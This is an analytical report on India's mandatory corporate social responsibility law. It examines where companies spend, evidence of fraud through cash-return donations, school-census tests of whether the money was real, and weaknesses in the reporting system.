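| Central government funds | 625 (6%) | 3,491 (13%) | 1,001 (3%) |
| All other causes | 1,000 (10%) | 2,552 (10%) | 4,726 (14%) |
| Not classified | 1,338 (13%) | 203 (1%) | 68 (under 1%) |
| Total | 10,066 | 26,211 | 34,909 |

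Companies shifted their CSR spending quickly during the pandemic, after the government told them that pandemic relief would count as CSR. In 2020–21, total spending rose only 5%, but health spending rose by half and transfers to central government funds nearly doubled. Companies funded these increases partly by cutting other CSR spending by about Rs 2,900 crore, and spending on art and culture fell by almost half. Education spending rose 55% in 2022–23, once the emergency had eased.

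Some causes on the Schedule VII list receive very little. In 2023–24 companies spent Rs 531 crore on animal welfare, Rs 454 crore on women's empowerment and Rs 39 crore on slums.

Within the large categories, companies favor a few kinds of project. Cramer and colleagues found that the most common education projects were building or renovating schools and supporting disabled or underprivileged children. The most common health projects were preventive care, check-up camps and mobile clinics, and the most common environmental project was tree planting. Many of these projects are easy to photograph and quick to finish. Singh suggests that companies may prefer visible projects because they can more easily take credit for them, though she does not test this.

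### Who runs the projects

The ministry's replies show how much went to central government funds but do not split the rest between companies' own foundations and outside charities. According to Clarion India's *Govt Admits Huge Gaps in CSR Oversight*, India also has no central public registry linking donors to the organizations that run their projects and the schools or clinics that benefit.

Cramer and colleagues searched project descriptions for the names of charities and phrases such as "donation to", and made a rough estimate that someone other than the company ran about 15% of projects. The true share is probably higher, because a company can hire a charity without naming it in a short description.

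Sattva reports that corporate foundations are taking on more of the work. Large spenders probably favor their own foundations for several reasons. A foundation needs staff, offices and accounts whether it spends Rs 1 crore or Rs 500 crore, so it makes sense only for a company with a large budget. It also lets the company choose where to spend, keep control of the money and avoid sharing credit with an outside charity. Some business families also had charitable trusts long before the law. The Tata Group set up one of India's first in 1892. However, the company's control over its foundation also makes misuse of the money easier to hide.

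The government funds that count as CSR include the Prime Minister's National Relief Fund and PM CARES, the prime minister's pandemic relief fund. The ministry's replies combine central funds on one line, so they do not show how much PM CARES received. Combined transfers peaked at Rs 3,491 crore in 2020–21 and fell to Rs 1,001 crore in 2023–24. Fulcrum counted Rs 943 crore in 2024–25, about 2% of spending. The end of the pandemic explains much of the fall, though Fulcrum takes it as a sign that companies prefer to run projects directly.

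State-owned companies sent a much larger share of their CSR money to central funds than private companies did. The ministry's figures imply shares of 22% and 12% in 2020–21, and 20% and 3% a year later. State-owned companies may have responded to pressure from the ministries that control them. They may also have had more money left over at the end of the year, and a transfer is the simplest way to dispose of it.

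### Do companies choose causes close to their business?

If companies know things that officials do not, we would expect them to spend more on causes close to their business. Cramer and colleagues tested this using the ministry's records of 124,813 projects by 11,487 firms from 2015 to 2019.

They began with a model in which a firm divides a fixed CSR budget among different types of project. With each type, it achieves a × (money spent)^r, where a is the firm's skill at that type. The exponent r is less than 1, so each extra rupee achieves less than the one before. The firm also gives each type a weight, b, for how much it cares about the result. The firm does best by its own weights when it splits the budget in proportion to (a × b)^(1/(1−r)). The best split for society follows the same formula, with society's weights in place of the firm's.

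Suppose r is 0.5, which makes the exponent 2, and a drug company is twice as good at health projects as at school projects. If it cares about both equally, it will spend four times as much on health, or 80% of its budget. But if school openings bring the company twice as much credit, it will split the money equally. A society that values the two causes equally would still want 80% to go to health. Cramer and colleagues call spending allocatively efficient if firms spend more on the types of project they are better at.

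No one has data on how good each firm is at each type of project, so Cramer and colleagues measured how similar a firm's business is to a cause. They compared companies' descriptions of their CSR projects with the official handbook that describes what each Indian industry makes and how. Word2Vec, a language tool, turned each text into a vector of 300 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The researchers measured an industry's closeness to a project by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is near 1 when the texts have very similar meanings. They then averaged this over all projects in a cause to get the industry's closeness to the cause.

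The results look sensible. Medical firms are close to health, and civil engineering firms are close to sanitation, drinking water and infrastructure. As a check, Cramer and colleagues compared industries and found that those that sell similar products, use similar inputs or trade heavily with each other also had similar descriptions.

Cramer and colleagues then estimated how closeness affects spending, after allowing for each firm's general habits and the popularity of each cause. A one-standard-deviation rise in closeness, about the gap between hunger and health for a medical firm, raised the chance that a firm would fund a cause at all by 2.1 percentage points from an average of 22.3% (a 9% increase). It also raised the cause's share of the firm's CSR budget by 1 percentage point from an average of 6.2% (a 16% increase). When they gave more weight to firms that spend more, the increase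 in budget share was 29%.

Companies lean toward causes close to their business, but that closeness explains little of where the money goes overall. Government spending on a cause predicted companies' spending on it about four times as strongly as closeness did. Many firms also concentrate their spending, with 35% putting more than 90% of their CSR money into one cause.

### Do companies fund causes they are good at or causes that help them?

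A company may fund a cause close to its business because it has the relevant skills, but also because the cause is useful to the company. A firm that trains young people in its trade may be preparing future employees, and a drug company that pays for check-up camps may meet future customers there. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a firm's skill from its preferences.

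There is one piece of evidence that skill plays a part. When a company was one standard deviation closer to a cause, it was about 5% less likely to hand the project to an outside organization. Companies may do this to use their own skills, but a company that benefits from a project also has reason to keep control of it.

Cramer and colleagues also did not measure results. Their test shows that a construction firm spends more on village roads than a bank does, but not that its roads are cheaper or last longer. Their measure may be a good guide to skill, but confirming that would require comparing the roads.

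This problem would be worse with an AI safety budget. AI developers' work is far closer to safety research than cement makers' work is to schools. They would probably be good at the research, but they would also have more reason to choose projects that improve their products.

### Why richer states get more

CSR spending is much more uneven across India's states than across causes. In Cramer and colleagues' data for 2015 to 2019, Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, had 9% of the population and received almost 30% of the money. Six states with 34% of the population received 66% of the money.

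States with 10% higher income per person received, on average, 18% more CSR spending per person. Richer states collect more tax, so government spending on the same causes also rose with income, but only about a fifth as steeply.

Much of the tilt comes from companies spending close to home. About 60% of the money went to projects in the company's headquarters state, judged by where it was registered, and large companies tend to be based in rich states. When Cramer and colleagues left out spending in headquarters states, the link with income fell by about half but was still more than twice as steep as the link for government spending, so companies also favored richer states when spending elsewhere.

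Singh found a similar preference at the district level, using about 500,000 project records from 2016 to 2023. An investment project in a district, such as a new plant, raised the chance that the company would do CSR there by about 4 percentage points for Indian firms and 10 for foreign ones. She suggests that foreign firms rely more on their own sites because they have fewer contacts among local charities and officials.

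Under the original law, companies were supposed to prefer the areas around their operations. In 2021 the ministry weakened that instruction and told them to weigh national priorities as well. Some of the tilt that Cramer and colleagues measured therefore came from companies following the law.

More recent figures suggest that the concentration has eased only a little. Maharashtra received 17% of all CSR money in 2023–24, but about a fifth of that year's spending was not assigned to a single state. Of the money that companies did assign, Maharashtra received 23%, and Cramer and colleagues' six states together received 60%. These shares are lower than those for 2015 to 2019, but the two sets of figures may treat unassigned projects differently. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because companies now report locations better than in 2019–20, when 38% of the money was unassigned.

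India's five poorest states received Rs 94 of CSR spending per person, while the five states with the least need received Rs 455, according to Sattva's 2026 report. These figures come from the firm's press release, carried in Business Standard's *India's CSR Spending Reaches Rs 40,794 Crore In FY25* (2026). Sattva measured poverty with an index that counts several kinds of deprivation besides low income. Maharashtra received nearly 19 times as much per person as Bihar, one of the poorest states.

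According to the same release, yearly CSR spending grew by Rs 3,382 crore in Maharashtra and by Rs 293 crore in Bihar between 2021–22 and 2024–25. By the ministry's figures, Bihar's spending more than doubled, from Rs 179 crore, while Maharashtra's grew by about 63%. Because Bihar started from such a low base, the gap in rupees still widened.

The government has its own list of lagging areas, which it calls aspirational districts, and ministers have urged companies to spend more there. The skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, did so in September 2026 at an event for CSR donors, according to IANS's *CSR must reach aspirational districts to support Viksit Bharat goal* (2026). But the government can only try to persuade them. In March a corporate affairs minister told Parliament that company boards decide where the money goes and that the government issues no directions, according to Hyderabad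 Mail's *Centre does not direct companies on CSR spending areas, says Harsh Malhotra* (2026).

The districts Sattva considers high-need, which may not match the official list, receive very little CSR money. Sattva estimates that redirecting another 5% of all CSR money to them would triple their funding, which implies that they now receive about 2.5% of the total, or roughly Rs 1,000 crore a year.

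### Is the spending efficient but unfair?

Cramer and colleagues conclude that mandated CSR may be an efficient way to pay for public goods, because firms spend more on causes close to their business, but an inequitable one, because they spend more in richer states.

Their own model makes this division hard to defend. Places, like causes, are types of project in it, and society's best split of the money depends on how much good a rupee does in each place. If a rupee does more good in Bihar than in Mumbai, as Cramer and colleagues assume, then the tilt toward richer states is a loss of efficiency as well as a matter of fairness.

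There are good arguments on the other side. A company probably knows the area around its factory and already has staff there, so it may get more done per rupee than it could in a distant district. State averages also hide differences within states, and a company in a rich state may be paying for a clinic in one of that state's poorest villages. Cramer and colleagues point out that without the law, much of the money might have gone to shareholders, who are probably far richer than the average Indian and mostly live in richer states. The alternative to CSR may therefore not have been public spending in Bihar.

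The comparison with shareholders shows that the law may be better than nothing, but not that companies choose locations well. The comparison with government spending suggests that they choose worse than officials do. Local knowledge also cannot explain why companies favor richer states when they spend away from home. In four causes where Cramer and colleagues could measure need, more money went to states that were already doing better. For example, education spending was higher in states with higher literacy.

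The word "efficient" also overstates the evidence on causes, which rests on similar descriptions and a modest effect. It seems fairer to say that companies slightly favor causes they may be good at and strongly favor places that need the money less.

### Do companies follow the government's priorities?

Singh treats the law as a way for the government to hand some of its social policy to companies. If so, it matters whether companies fill gaps or repeat what the government already does. Her terms can mislead, because she calls a company a "complement" when it spends on the same things as the government and a "substitute" when it spends on different things.

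Companies gave a slightly smaller share of their CSR money in a state to causes that received more of the state government's budget. When a cause received 10 percentage points more of the budget, its share of CSR money was 0.73 percentage points lower according to Singh's text, or about 1.1 points lower based on the estimate in her results. She found this pattern among both Indian and foreign companies.

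Cramer and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compare national totals and find that companies and the government divide their money among causes in much the same way, with a correlation of about 0.8. Both spend heavily on education, for example. Singh removes each cause's general popularity and looks only at differences between states and years. So companies can share the government's broad priorities and still spend a little less on a cause where their own state already spends a lot.

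At the national level, Singh found no overall link between companies' choices and the central government's budget, though larger Indian companies followed the budget more closely than smaller ones. Companies with a record of CSR before the law were also closer to the government's pattern than other companies were, but their combined estimate is still slightly negative. Her estimates therefore support a weaker claim than her conclusion that these companies act as complements to the central government.

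Singh also found that companies did not favor states run by the prime minister's party and its allies. Those states received a share of each company's CSR money about 1 percentage point smaller than other states did. Her design cannot rule out other reasons for these patterns, because state budgets change alongside many other things that affect companies.

### Elections

Political influence is clearer in how much companies spend around elections. Aggarwal (2024), in *The Politics of Mandatory Corporate Philanthropy*, studied business groups, sets of linked companies that a founding family usually controls. Companies in these groups cut CSR spending by 25% and gave more to politicians when the state where they had their headquarters held an election, according to Aggarwal's summary of the paper on Oxford Law Blogs.

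Aggarwal explains this as a bargain. A company first decides how much to spend on things that earn no profit, including charity and political donations. Politicians normally benefit from a new school in their area, but as an election approaches they need campaign money more, so they press companies to move money from charity to political donations. A family-controlled company whose managers answer to few outsiders can do this easily. The effect was smaller where institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more of the company.

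This evidence is fairly strong because Indian states vote in different years, on a calendar that companies do not control, so researchers can compare companies facing an election with those that are not. Official donations rose as CSR spending fell, which is consistent with companies replacing one with the other. The evidence for illicit payments is weaker because Aggarwal relies on a rise in companies' cash holdings, which could have many causes.

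The law bars companies from counting political donations as CSR, but companies still cut CSR spending to fund those donations. The newer rules on unspent CSR money should make this harder, though a company can still delay an ongoing project until after an election.

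## Was the reported spending real, and did it help anyone?

Every spending figure so far comes from companies' own reports, and a company can report money it never really gave away. Indian courts and investigators have described schemes in which a donation to a charity returns to the donor as cash. The largest sum officials have alleged is less than 1% of CSR spending over the same period, but nobody knows how much fraud goes undetected. School records are an independent check because companies do not write them. Districts where companies reported more spending on schools gained more pupils, teachers and toilets. This suggests that much of the money was real, though it is harder to say how much good it did.

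### How a fake donation works

Suppose the manufacturer that owes Rs 1.6 crore sends the money by bank transfer to a charitable trust. The trust issues a receipt, then pays most of the money to shell companies for building work or equipment that never appears. The shell companies return it in cash to the manufacturer's owners, minus an intermediary's commission. The bank records, the receipt and the annual report all show that the manufacturer spent Rs 1.6 crore on CSR. *Bogus transactions by assesses* (2017), a report by India's government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, describes this general way of faking donations and adds that the money passes through several layers to avoid detection.

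Trustees and staff in three cases described below admitted to commissions of 0.25%, 3%, and 7% or 8%. On Rs 1.6 crore, those rates come to between Rs 40,000 and about Rs 13 lakh, so the owners would recover at least 92% of the money.

The main attraction for the owners is that they meet the company's legal duty and obtain cash that the tax office does not know about. Saving tax matters less, since companies cannot normally deduct CSR spending from their taxable income. A family that owns its company outright gets back its own money, but in a listed company all the shareholders bear the cost while the insiders keep the cash.

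India's CSR system makes such schemes easy to hide. Chhaochharia and colleagues found more than 6,000 names of organizations that ran projects for listed companies between 2015 and 2018, or about 3,600 after roughly merging similar names. Among projects with a named organization, only 9% used one that had worked for more than ten companies. About 40% of projects had no named organization, and CSR spending, unlike other expenses, did not require an outside audit.

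A company needs an outside trust for this trick because the law makes it spend outside its business. An AI developer that spent a safety budget on its own staff could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work without a trust or any transfer of cash.

### What courts have found

The clearest finding comes from the Supreme Court of India's *Commissioner of Income Tax (Exemptions), Kolkata vs Batanagar Education and Research Trust* (2021). The managing trustee of a college trust admitted that donations worth about Rs 6.03 crore were bogus and that the trust had sent back Rs 5.96 crore, almost 99%. A middleman supplied the donors, their cheques and the names of seven recipients for the returned money, which the trust recorded as building costs. The trust took part because it wanted to show banks a larger balance sheet when applying for loans. The judges ruled that the donations were bogus and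 that the tax authorities had been right to cancel the trust's registration.

The case also involved a second institution, whose staff said that about nine brokers brought it donations, of which it kept 7% or 8%. Most of the donations at issue dated from 2011 to 2013, so the trick is older than Section 135, which gave companies a new reason to use it.

A later case did concern CSR, and the tax office lost. In ITAT Mumbai's *DCIT-2(1)(1), Mumbai vs. Kolar Paper Mills Ltd, Mumbai* (2025), the city's income-tax tribunal considered a paper company's Rs 49 lakh donation to a trust called Aadhar Foundation. A trustee had admitted under oath that the trust returned donations, mostly in cash, for an average commission of 0.25%. The tax office called the donation bogus and added it to the company's taxable income. The tribunal upheld an earlier decision in the company's favor. The company had never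 deducted the donation, so the tax office was taxing the same money twice, and it had no proof that this company had got any cash back.

The ruling does not clear the trust or decide whether the company had met its CSR duty, but it shows why such cases are hard to win. The company defended itself with its bank statement and the trust's receipt, both of which a fake donation would produce. The tax claim also failed partly because companies get no tax deduction for CSR. By contrast, *ITAT Upholds Disallowance Of Donations That Were Part Of Cash-return Accommodation* (Kumari, 2026) reports that an individual lost his deduction for a Rs 1 lakh donation after a trustee admitted returning donors' cash for a 3% commission.

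### What investigators allege

In August 2025 income-tax officers searched more than 30 places in six states. caalley's *I-T dept launches crackdown on tax evasion, misuse of CSR donations* (2025), which reprints a Hindustan Times report, names three trusts, one each in Mathura, Bhilwara and Ahmedabad. A senior official said the trusts had diverted more than Rs 800 crore of CSR donations and that "not a single penny" had gone into social work. He also mentioned more than Rs 10,000 crore in bogus transfers abroad but did not describe that sum as CSR money.

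Officials made these claims while the searches were under way, and no court had tested them. Reports also differ on basic facts. The CSR Journal's *IT Department Busts ₹800 Crore CSR Fund Diversion Scheme* (2025) spreads the Rs 800 crore over about three years and lists a different set of six states. It also reports that some company insiders took part and that the tax department planned to act against donors as well as charities. In December 2025 the national tax board said searches of trusts and minor political parties had produced evidence of "bogus CSR by companies", according to Lokmat Times.

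In October 2026, the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, made more detailed allegations. According to IANS's *Rs 200 crore CSR racket* (2026), the agency believes that a man with no medical qualification posed as a doctor for nearly three decades and ran a network of health charities that received Rs 200 crore of CSR money. At least 40 state-owned companies and banks gave to them. The agency says they did so mainly because elected representatives or their staff recommended the charities. It also says the charities completed some projects only in part and inflated suppliers' bills to extract the rest of the money.

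The agency alleges that the private donors got most of their money back in cash, which would make them participants, while the state-owned companies may only have failed to check where their money went. On 23 November a Mumbai court allowed the agency to arrest the man. Joshi (2026), in *CSR Fund Fraud Case*, quotes the judge as seeing his involvement "prima facie", meaning on a first look at the evidence, which is enough for an arrest but is not a verdict.

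These sums are small compared with the roughly Rs 1.07 lakh crore of CSR spending that companies reported in the three years to March 2025. The alleged Rs 800 crore would be about 0.75% of that total if it fell in those years. The Rs 200 crore would be about 0.5% of the 2024–25 total even if all of it fell in that year.

But officials can only count the schemes they find, and they search trusts that already look suspicious, so the criminal cases don't show how much fraud they missed. If they caught 10% of the fraud, it would account for 7.5% of spending, and if they caught 2%, it would account for more than a third.

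### Checking the money against school records

Chhaochharia and colleagues instead compared schools in districts that supposedly received CSR money with schools elsewhere. If companies had mostly faked their CSR, the schools in those districts should look no better.

They took the projects that companies listed on India's National Stock Exchange reported from 2014–15 to 2017–18 and picked out those that could involve elementary schools (classes 1 to 8). They added up the money by district and matched it with a yearly government census of schools, which records pupils, teachers and facilities. The data cover 609 districts over seven years, three before the law and four after it. They could assign only 57% of the money to a district, because companies described the other projects as nationwide or statewide.

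They compared changes in each district with changes in other districts in the same state and year, at a similar level of urbanization. This removes any permanent difference between districts and any statewide trend. An extra Rs 1 million (Rs 10 lakh) of reported school spending was associated with 49 more pupils in the same year and 89 more in the next, a total of 138 pupil-years (one pupil-year is one child enrolled for one year). A May 2021 draft gave only 49, which matches the same-year effect, and the July 2022 version added the following year.

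For each Rs 1 million, the schools also gained about six teachers, three to four girls' toilets, nearly four boys' toilets, seven computers and 1,000 books. These are again two-year totals, and some of the second-year gains are too uncertain to rely on. The pupil estimates are also imprecise. The estimate of 89 has a margin of error of about 80 in either direction.

Companies may have put their money into districts that were about to do well anyway. But companies spend close to home and owe a share of their profits, so districts that were home to very profitable companies in 2009–2011, before the law, were bound to receive more CSR money once it began. Chhaochharia and colleagues therefore compared the top tenth of districts by profit per school with the others, before and after 2014–15.

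In the top districts, education CSR per school rose by about Rs 12,000 a year more than elsewhere in the first two years and Rs 16,000 a year more in the next two, for a four-year total of Rs 56,000. Enrollment per school rose by 2.1 pupils more than elsewhere in each of the first two years and 4.1 more in each of the next two, for a total of 12.4 pupil-years. That works out to 221 pupil-years per Rs 1 million. The two groups of districts followed parallel trends before the law and diverged only afterwards.

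This comparison is less vulnerable to bias from companies picking promising districts, but its results are fragile. If CSR had no effect, chance would produce a gain at least as large as the one in the first two years about 17% of the time, and one at least as large as the later gain about 5% of the time. The check on earlier trends is also weak. Chhaochharia and colleagues dropped 269 districts from the first year because the school census disagreed badly with official statistics. Restoring the dropped data made the later gain slightly larger but less certain.

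### What a year of school cost

CSR spending of Rs 1 million for 138 pupil-years works out to about Rs 7,250 per pupil-year. Chhaochharia and colleagues compare this with the median amount that eight state governments spent per pupil, which was Rs 16,569 in 2014–15 and Rs 24,433 in 2017–18. They conclude that CSR achieved at least as much per rupee as state spending.

The comparison sets the government's average cost, which is all spending divided by all pupils, against CSR's marginal cost, which is the extra spending that goes with each extra pupil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school of 100 pupils costs Rs 20 lakh a year to run, or Rs 20,000 per pupil. If ten more children fill empty desks, the school may need only Rs 30,000 more for books and uniforms. The extra pupils cost Rs 3,000 each, although the school is no more efficient than before. The government's next ten pupils might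 also be cheap, or they might be expensive if the children still out of school are the hardest to reach. Chhaochharia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still use the average as a benchmark.

Their own alternative estimates also give very different costs.

| How Chhaochharia and colleagues count | Pupil-years per Rs 1 million | Cost per pupil-year |
|---|---|---|
| Same year only | 49 | Rs 20,400 |
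| Same year and the next | 138 | Rs 7,250 |
| Same year and the next two | 219 | Rs 4,570 |
| Same year and the next, splitting multi-district projects equally | 102 | Rs 9,850 |
| Top districts, education CSR only | 221 | Rs 4,520 |
| Top districts, all CSR | 55 | Rs 18,200 |

The last row changes the estimate most. The top districts received more CSR of every kind, and health or anti-poverty projects may also keep children in school. Dividing the same gain in pupils by all the CSR money gives 55 pupil-years, which Chhaochharia and colleagues treat as the lowest reasonable estimate. At that rate, CSR's cost per pupil is about the same as the state's.

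The cost per extra pupil could also be higher because the data leave out companies not listed on the exchange. In the law's first year, listed companies reported about 62% of all CSR spending. If the other companies spent in the same districts, each extra pupil cost about Rs 11,600, rather than the main estimate of Rs 7,250.

### Why did only private schools gain?

Almost all the extra pupils were in private unaided schools, which receive no government money. For each Rs 1 million, these schools gained about 154 pupil-years. Government schools gained 39 and private schools with government aid lost 31, but neither figure is reliably different from zero.

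Chhaochharia and colleagues take this result as support for their method. They argue that government spending should have helped government schools the most, and that a local economic boom should have helped every type of school. They also argue that a school started by a company would almost certainly be private and unaided.

That argument is weaker than it looks. They found no increase in the number of new schools, so the gains came in existing ones, and it is unclear why companies would improve existing private schools so much more than government schools. A boom might not help every type of school either, because as parents earn more, some will move their children from free government schools to private ones that charge fees.

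Simple switching within a district cannot explain the whole result, because it would leave total enrollment unchanged. But pupils could move in ways that do raise the total:

- Families may have moved to the prosperous districts for work and brought their children with them. The country would then have no more children in school than before.
- A government school that loses a pupil may keep the name on its register, because its funding depends on enrollment. Chhaochharia and colleagues note that government schools have this incentive to overstate. The child would then count twice.
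- The census missed some private schools. If an old school began to report during these years, its pupils would look like extra enrollment.

The missing schools can explain only part of the result. For each Rs 1 million of CSR, the number of existing schools in the census rose by about 0.24. Chhaochharia and colleagues think CSR saved schools that would have closed, but late reporting would produce the same increase. Even if late reporting caused the whole increase, it would account for only about 33 of the 138 pupil-years, at an average of about 139 pupils per school.

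Toilets are better evidence. Schools in the census had about three toilets each, so late reporting would explain less than one of the seven extra toilets. Families moving to another district would not change the number of toilets, and schools have less to gain from inventing them because government funding depends mainly on enrollment. The toilet estimates are also among the steadier ones. In the top districts, boys' toilets rose clearly in both periods after the law, and girls' toilets rose clearly in the first period.

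The private schools get no government support, so they have to pay their teachers mostly from fees. A company may have paid for a classroom while parents paid for the lessons in it. The Rs 7,250 would then be only the company's share of the cost, whereas the state's figure covers nearly everything. This would also explain how Rs 1 million could be associated with six more teachers as well as the toilets, computers and books, since that sum could hardly have paid for them all.

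None of this shows that the children learned more. Chhaochharia and colleagues had no test scores. They found no increase in the number of pupils repeating a year, but the average school recorded fewer than one repeater a year, so this measure could not have revealed much.

### How much fraud could the result hide?

Chhaochharia and colleagues conclude that most of the reported money was not "tunnelled away", or diverted to insiders. This is a reasonable reading, since schools would not have gained teachers and toilets if the money had never arrived.

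The average of 138 pupil-years per Rs 1 million does not rule out a lot of fraud, because it covers every rupee that companies reported. If half of the reported spending were fake and the rest achieved 276 pupil-years per Rs 1 million, the average would be the same. Nobody knows how much Rs 1 million should achieve when all of it is really spent, so we can't use the average to calculate the share that went missing. A loss of 1%, as the criminal cases suggest, would not be detectable in these data, and neither would a loss of 10%.

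The sample may also have less fraud than Indian companies as a whole. Outside shareholders and journalists watch listed companies, whereas the owner of an unlisted company can take back its donations with fewer people noticing. The data end in March 2018, before the rules on unspent money gave companies without enough good projects a stronger reason to get rid of the money by a deadline.

### Beyond schools

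Education received about 35% of listed companies' CSR money in these years, and Chhaochharia and colleagues chose it because they could measure it with the school census. Their results provide little evidence about the check-up camps, tree planting and job training that the rest of the money paid for. Some of these may have helped less. For example, a day-long health camp may do much less good than a toilet that lasts for years.

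Indonesia offers some evidence of a different benefit, reduced pollution. In 2007 it required limited-liability companies in natural-resource industries to carry out CSR, which its law defines broadly enough to include how they run their own operations. In *Corporate Social Responsibility, Production, and Environment*, Fujisaki (2026) matched manufacturers with a census of villages and compared changes in villages with more and less exposure to covered firms. Villages with more exposure reported fewer pollution incidents, but Fujisaki found no effect on other public goods.

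Covered firms in Indonesia burned less coal and more of a cleaner gas, which fits the finding that nearby villages became cleaner. Villagers gained from this change, but India's law would not have counted it as CSR because it was part of the firms' normal business. An Indian company that did the same would still owe its full 2%.

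## How much do the mandated reports reveal?

The reports show how much each company says it spent, what it spent the money on, and roughly where. They seldom show what the money achieved, and few people outside the company check them. Since 2021 the largest spenders have had to commission independent studies of their bigger finished projects, but in November 2026 the ministry proposed making those studies voluntary.

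### What companies file

Every covered company must include an annual CSR report in its board's report to shareholders, using a format the ministry sets. Rule 8 of the ministry's CSR rules, reproduced in ICAI's *CSR Reporting*, also requires a foreign company to attach the report to the balance sheet it files in India.

The company separately files Form CSR-2 with the Registrar of Companies. Smile Foundation's *CSR in India*, a charity's guide to the law, says the form covers how much the company owed and spent, details of each project and the organization that ran it, the reasons for any shortfall, and where unspent money went. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the ministry puts the data online by state, year, company and project, according to New Kerala's *India's CSR Spending Tops ₹1.44 Lakh Crore, MCA21 Sees 3.84 Crore Filings*.

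The online data matter most for unlisted companies, which do not have to publish their annual reports. *1st Report on CSR Spent of Unlisted Private Companies in India (FY15-16)*, compiled by the news site India CSR from what it could find by January 2017, covered 305 companies. They had spent Rs 708 crore of the Rs 954 crore they owed, or 74%. Sattva Consulting's *Key Insights from the State of CSR Report 2024* (2024) covers 2,072 listed companies, less than a tenth of the roughly 24,000 companies that were filing by 2022–23, judging by its counts.

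### What one entry tells a reader

India CSR's *Bajaj Auto Reports Rs 105 Cr Unspent CSR Amount Despite Significant Spending* gives the figures that Bajaj Auto, a large motorcycle maker, reported for 2023–24. The company spent Rs 20.32 crore on projects, Rs 5.53 crore on administration and nothing on impact assessment. It moved another Rs 105.87 crore into its Unspent CSR Account on 15 April 2024. These amounts total about Rs 132 crore, of which the company spent about a fifth within the year. Administration made up 21% of the money spent that year, but 4% of the total.

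Bajaj Auto attributed the gap partly to running its CSR in "project mode", and the law lets a company hold money for a continuing project for three years. A reader can see that the company followed the procedure for unspent money, but can't tell from these totals whether Rs 106 crore of projects were really under way.

Project-level data give more detail about where the money was spent and on what. If the manufacturer from earlier sections built classrooms for Rs 56 lakh, the average cost of a project, its entry would typically give its name, a short description such as "construction of classrooms", the education category, the district, the amount and perhaps the charity that did the work.

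A reader can use that entry to apply the first of the five tests, whether reported spending rises. The second test is whether the company really spent the money. For that, the entry includes at most a charity's name, and it would look the same if the charity had secretly returned the cash. It doesn't show whether the company would have built the classrooms anyway, how many it built, or whether any teacher came. The form doesn't cover the manufacturer's conduct in its own factory.

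### How complete are the reports?

Many entries give less detail than that one. In the law's early years, companies often left out the organization that ran a project or the district where it took place. Their location reporting has improved but is still incomplete.

Jumde (2020), in *The law on CSR in India*, compared companies' CSR disclosures for 2018–19 with the law's requirements. She found that many companies fell short on spending and other duties, and that many took a "tick-box" approach, filling in each item with little substance. There were signs in some disclosures that companies were getting round the law to serve their own interests. Government-owned companies mainly followed the directions of national and state governments. The study was qualitative, so it is better at identifying kinds of failure than at measuring how common each one is, and it covers a year before the 2021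 rules tightened reporting.

State-owned companies also have to report to too many agencies. Taneja's *Mandatory corporate social responsibility in India* (2021), a study based on interviews about these companies, describes several government agencies that regulate their CSR reporting. Each agency asks for a different format and often different data. Companies may spend so much effort filling in forms that they have little left for finding out what their projects did. The study recommends a single regulator.

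### The reasons companies give for spending too little

A company that spends less than it owes must say why. KPMG (2015), an accounting and consulting firm, looked at the law's first year and found that, of the 84 large companies in its survey that had a duty to spend, 52 had spent less than 2%. All but one of the 52 gave an explanation, and a quarter promised to carry the money into the next year. Dharmapala and Khanna judged such first-year explanations weak.

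Eight years later, Sattva looked at the 2,072 listed companies for 2022–23 and found that about 294 had unspent money. The table groups them by the reason they gave.

| Stated reason | Companies |
|---|---|
| The company moved the money to its Unspent CSR Account | 127 |
| The company will release the money as its project plan requires | 25 |
| Delays in carrying out the work, getting approvals or finding a partner | 20 |
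| The company plans to send the money to PM CARES | 8 |
| Other reasons | About 6 |
| No reason given | About 108 |

Most of these answers don't explain why the money was left over. A company that says it moved the money to the required account, for example, has just given its location. Only the 20 companies that cited delays, about 7% of those with unspent money, gave a cause. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a company may have given both a cause and a destination, and Sattva appears to have counted each company once.

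Explanations seem to have got worse, with one in 52 missing in KPMG's survey and more than a third in Sattva's, but the samples differ and the law changed in between. KPMG surveyed large companies, which have staff to write explanations, while Sattva's group was far wider. In 2015, a company that spent too little had only its explanation as a defense. Since 2021, it must hand over the unspent money or set it aside, whatever explanation it gives.

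Some reasons for leaving money unspent are good. For example, a company that pays a builder at the end of each phase will have money left if a phase runs late. Excellence Enablers, a corporate governance advisory firm, accepts that some explanations are valid but finds that others "seem more like excuses".

Amit Tandon's *India needs flexible corporate rules that move beyond box-ticking* (Business Standard, 2026) offers a reason why the excuses lasted. Comply-or-explain began in Britain in 1992 as a rule about how boards run companies, and it depends on shareholders reading the explanations and objecting to bad ones. Shareholders care whether a board is well run because their own money is at stake. CSR benefits other people, so investors had little to gain by challenging a thin explanation for a delayed clinic. The villagers who stood to benefit from the clinic were unlikely to read the annual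 report.

### Who checks the filings?

The first check is internal. Rule 4(5) of the CSR rules requires the board to satisfy itself that the money was spent as it had approved, and the chief financial officer to certify this. Certification makes one senior person answerable, but the officer works for the company and often has to rely on the charity's own account of what it did.

Outside auditors had no duty to check CSR spending in the law's early years, and their role is still limited. A 2020 government order on auditors' reports added one CSR item, on whether the company moved its unspent CSR money to the proper account or fund. An auditor can confirm this from bank records without visiting any of the funded projects.

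The registry handles far too many documents to read them closely. According to New Kerala, companies made about 38.4 million filings between 2021 and 2025, and the system approved 33.3 million of them, or 87%, through what the ministry calls a straight-through process. These figures cover all company filings, so the rate for CSR forms may differ.

The ministry has also acknowledged that it does not collect some information a watchdog would want. Clarion India reports that V. Sivadasan, an opposition member of Parliament, asked the ministry about schools and hospitals that receive CSR money. The ministry replied that it keeps no record of whether they charge fees for the same services, and no list of those in which the donor company or its associates hold a financial stake. It said the Companies Act does not require it to keep such information, and pointed to the general disclosures of related-party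 dealings in company accounts. These gaps add to the lack of a public register of donors, charities and projects.

The public data don't record school fees or ownership, which makes the evidence on schools harder to judge because almost all the extra pupils were in private schools funded mainly by fees. The data don't show whether a company paid for a poor child's education or for a better building at a school that kept charging parents full price, or whether the company owned the school.

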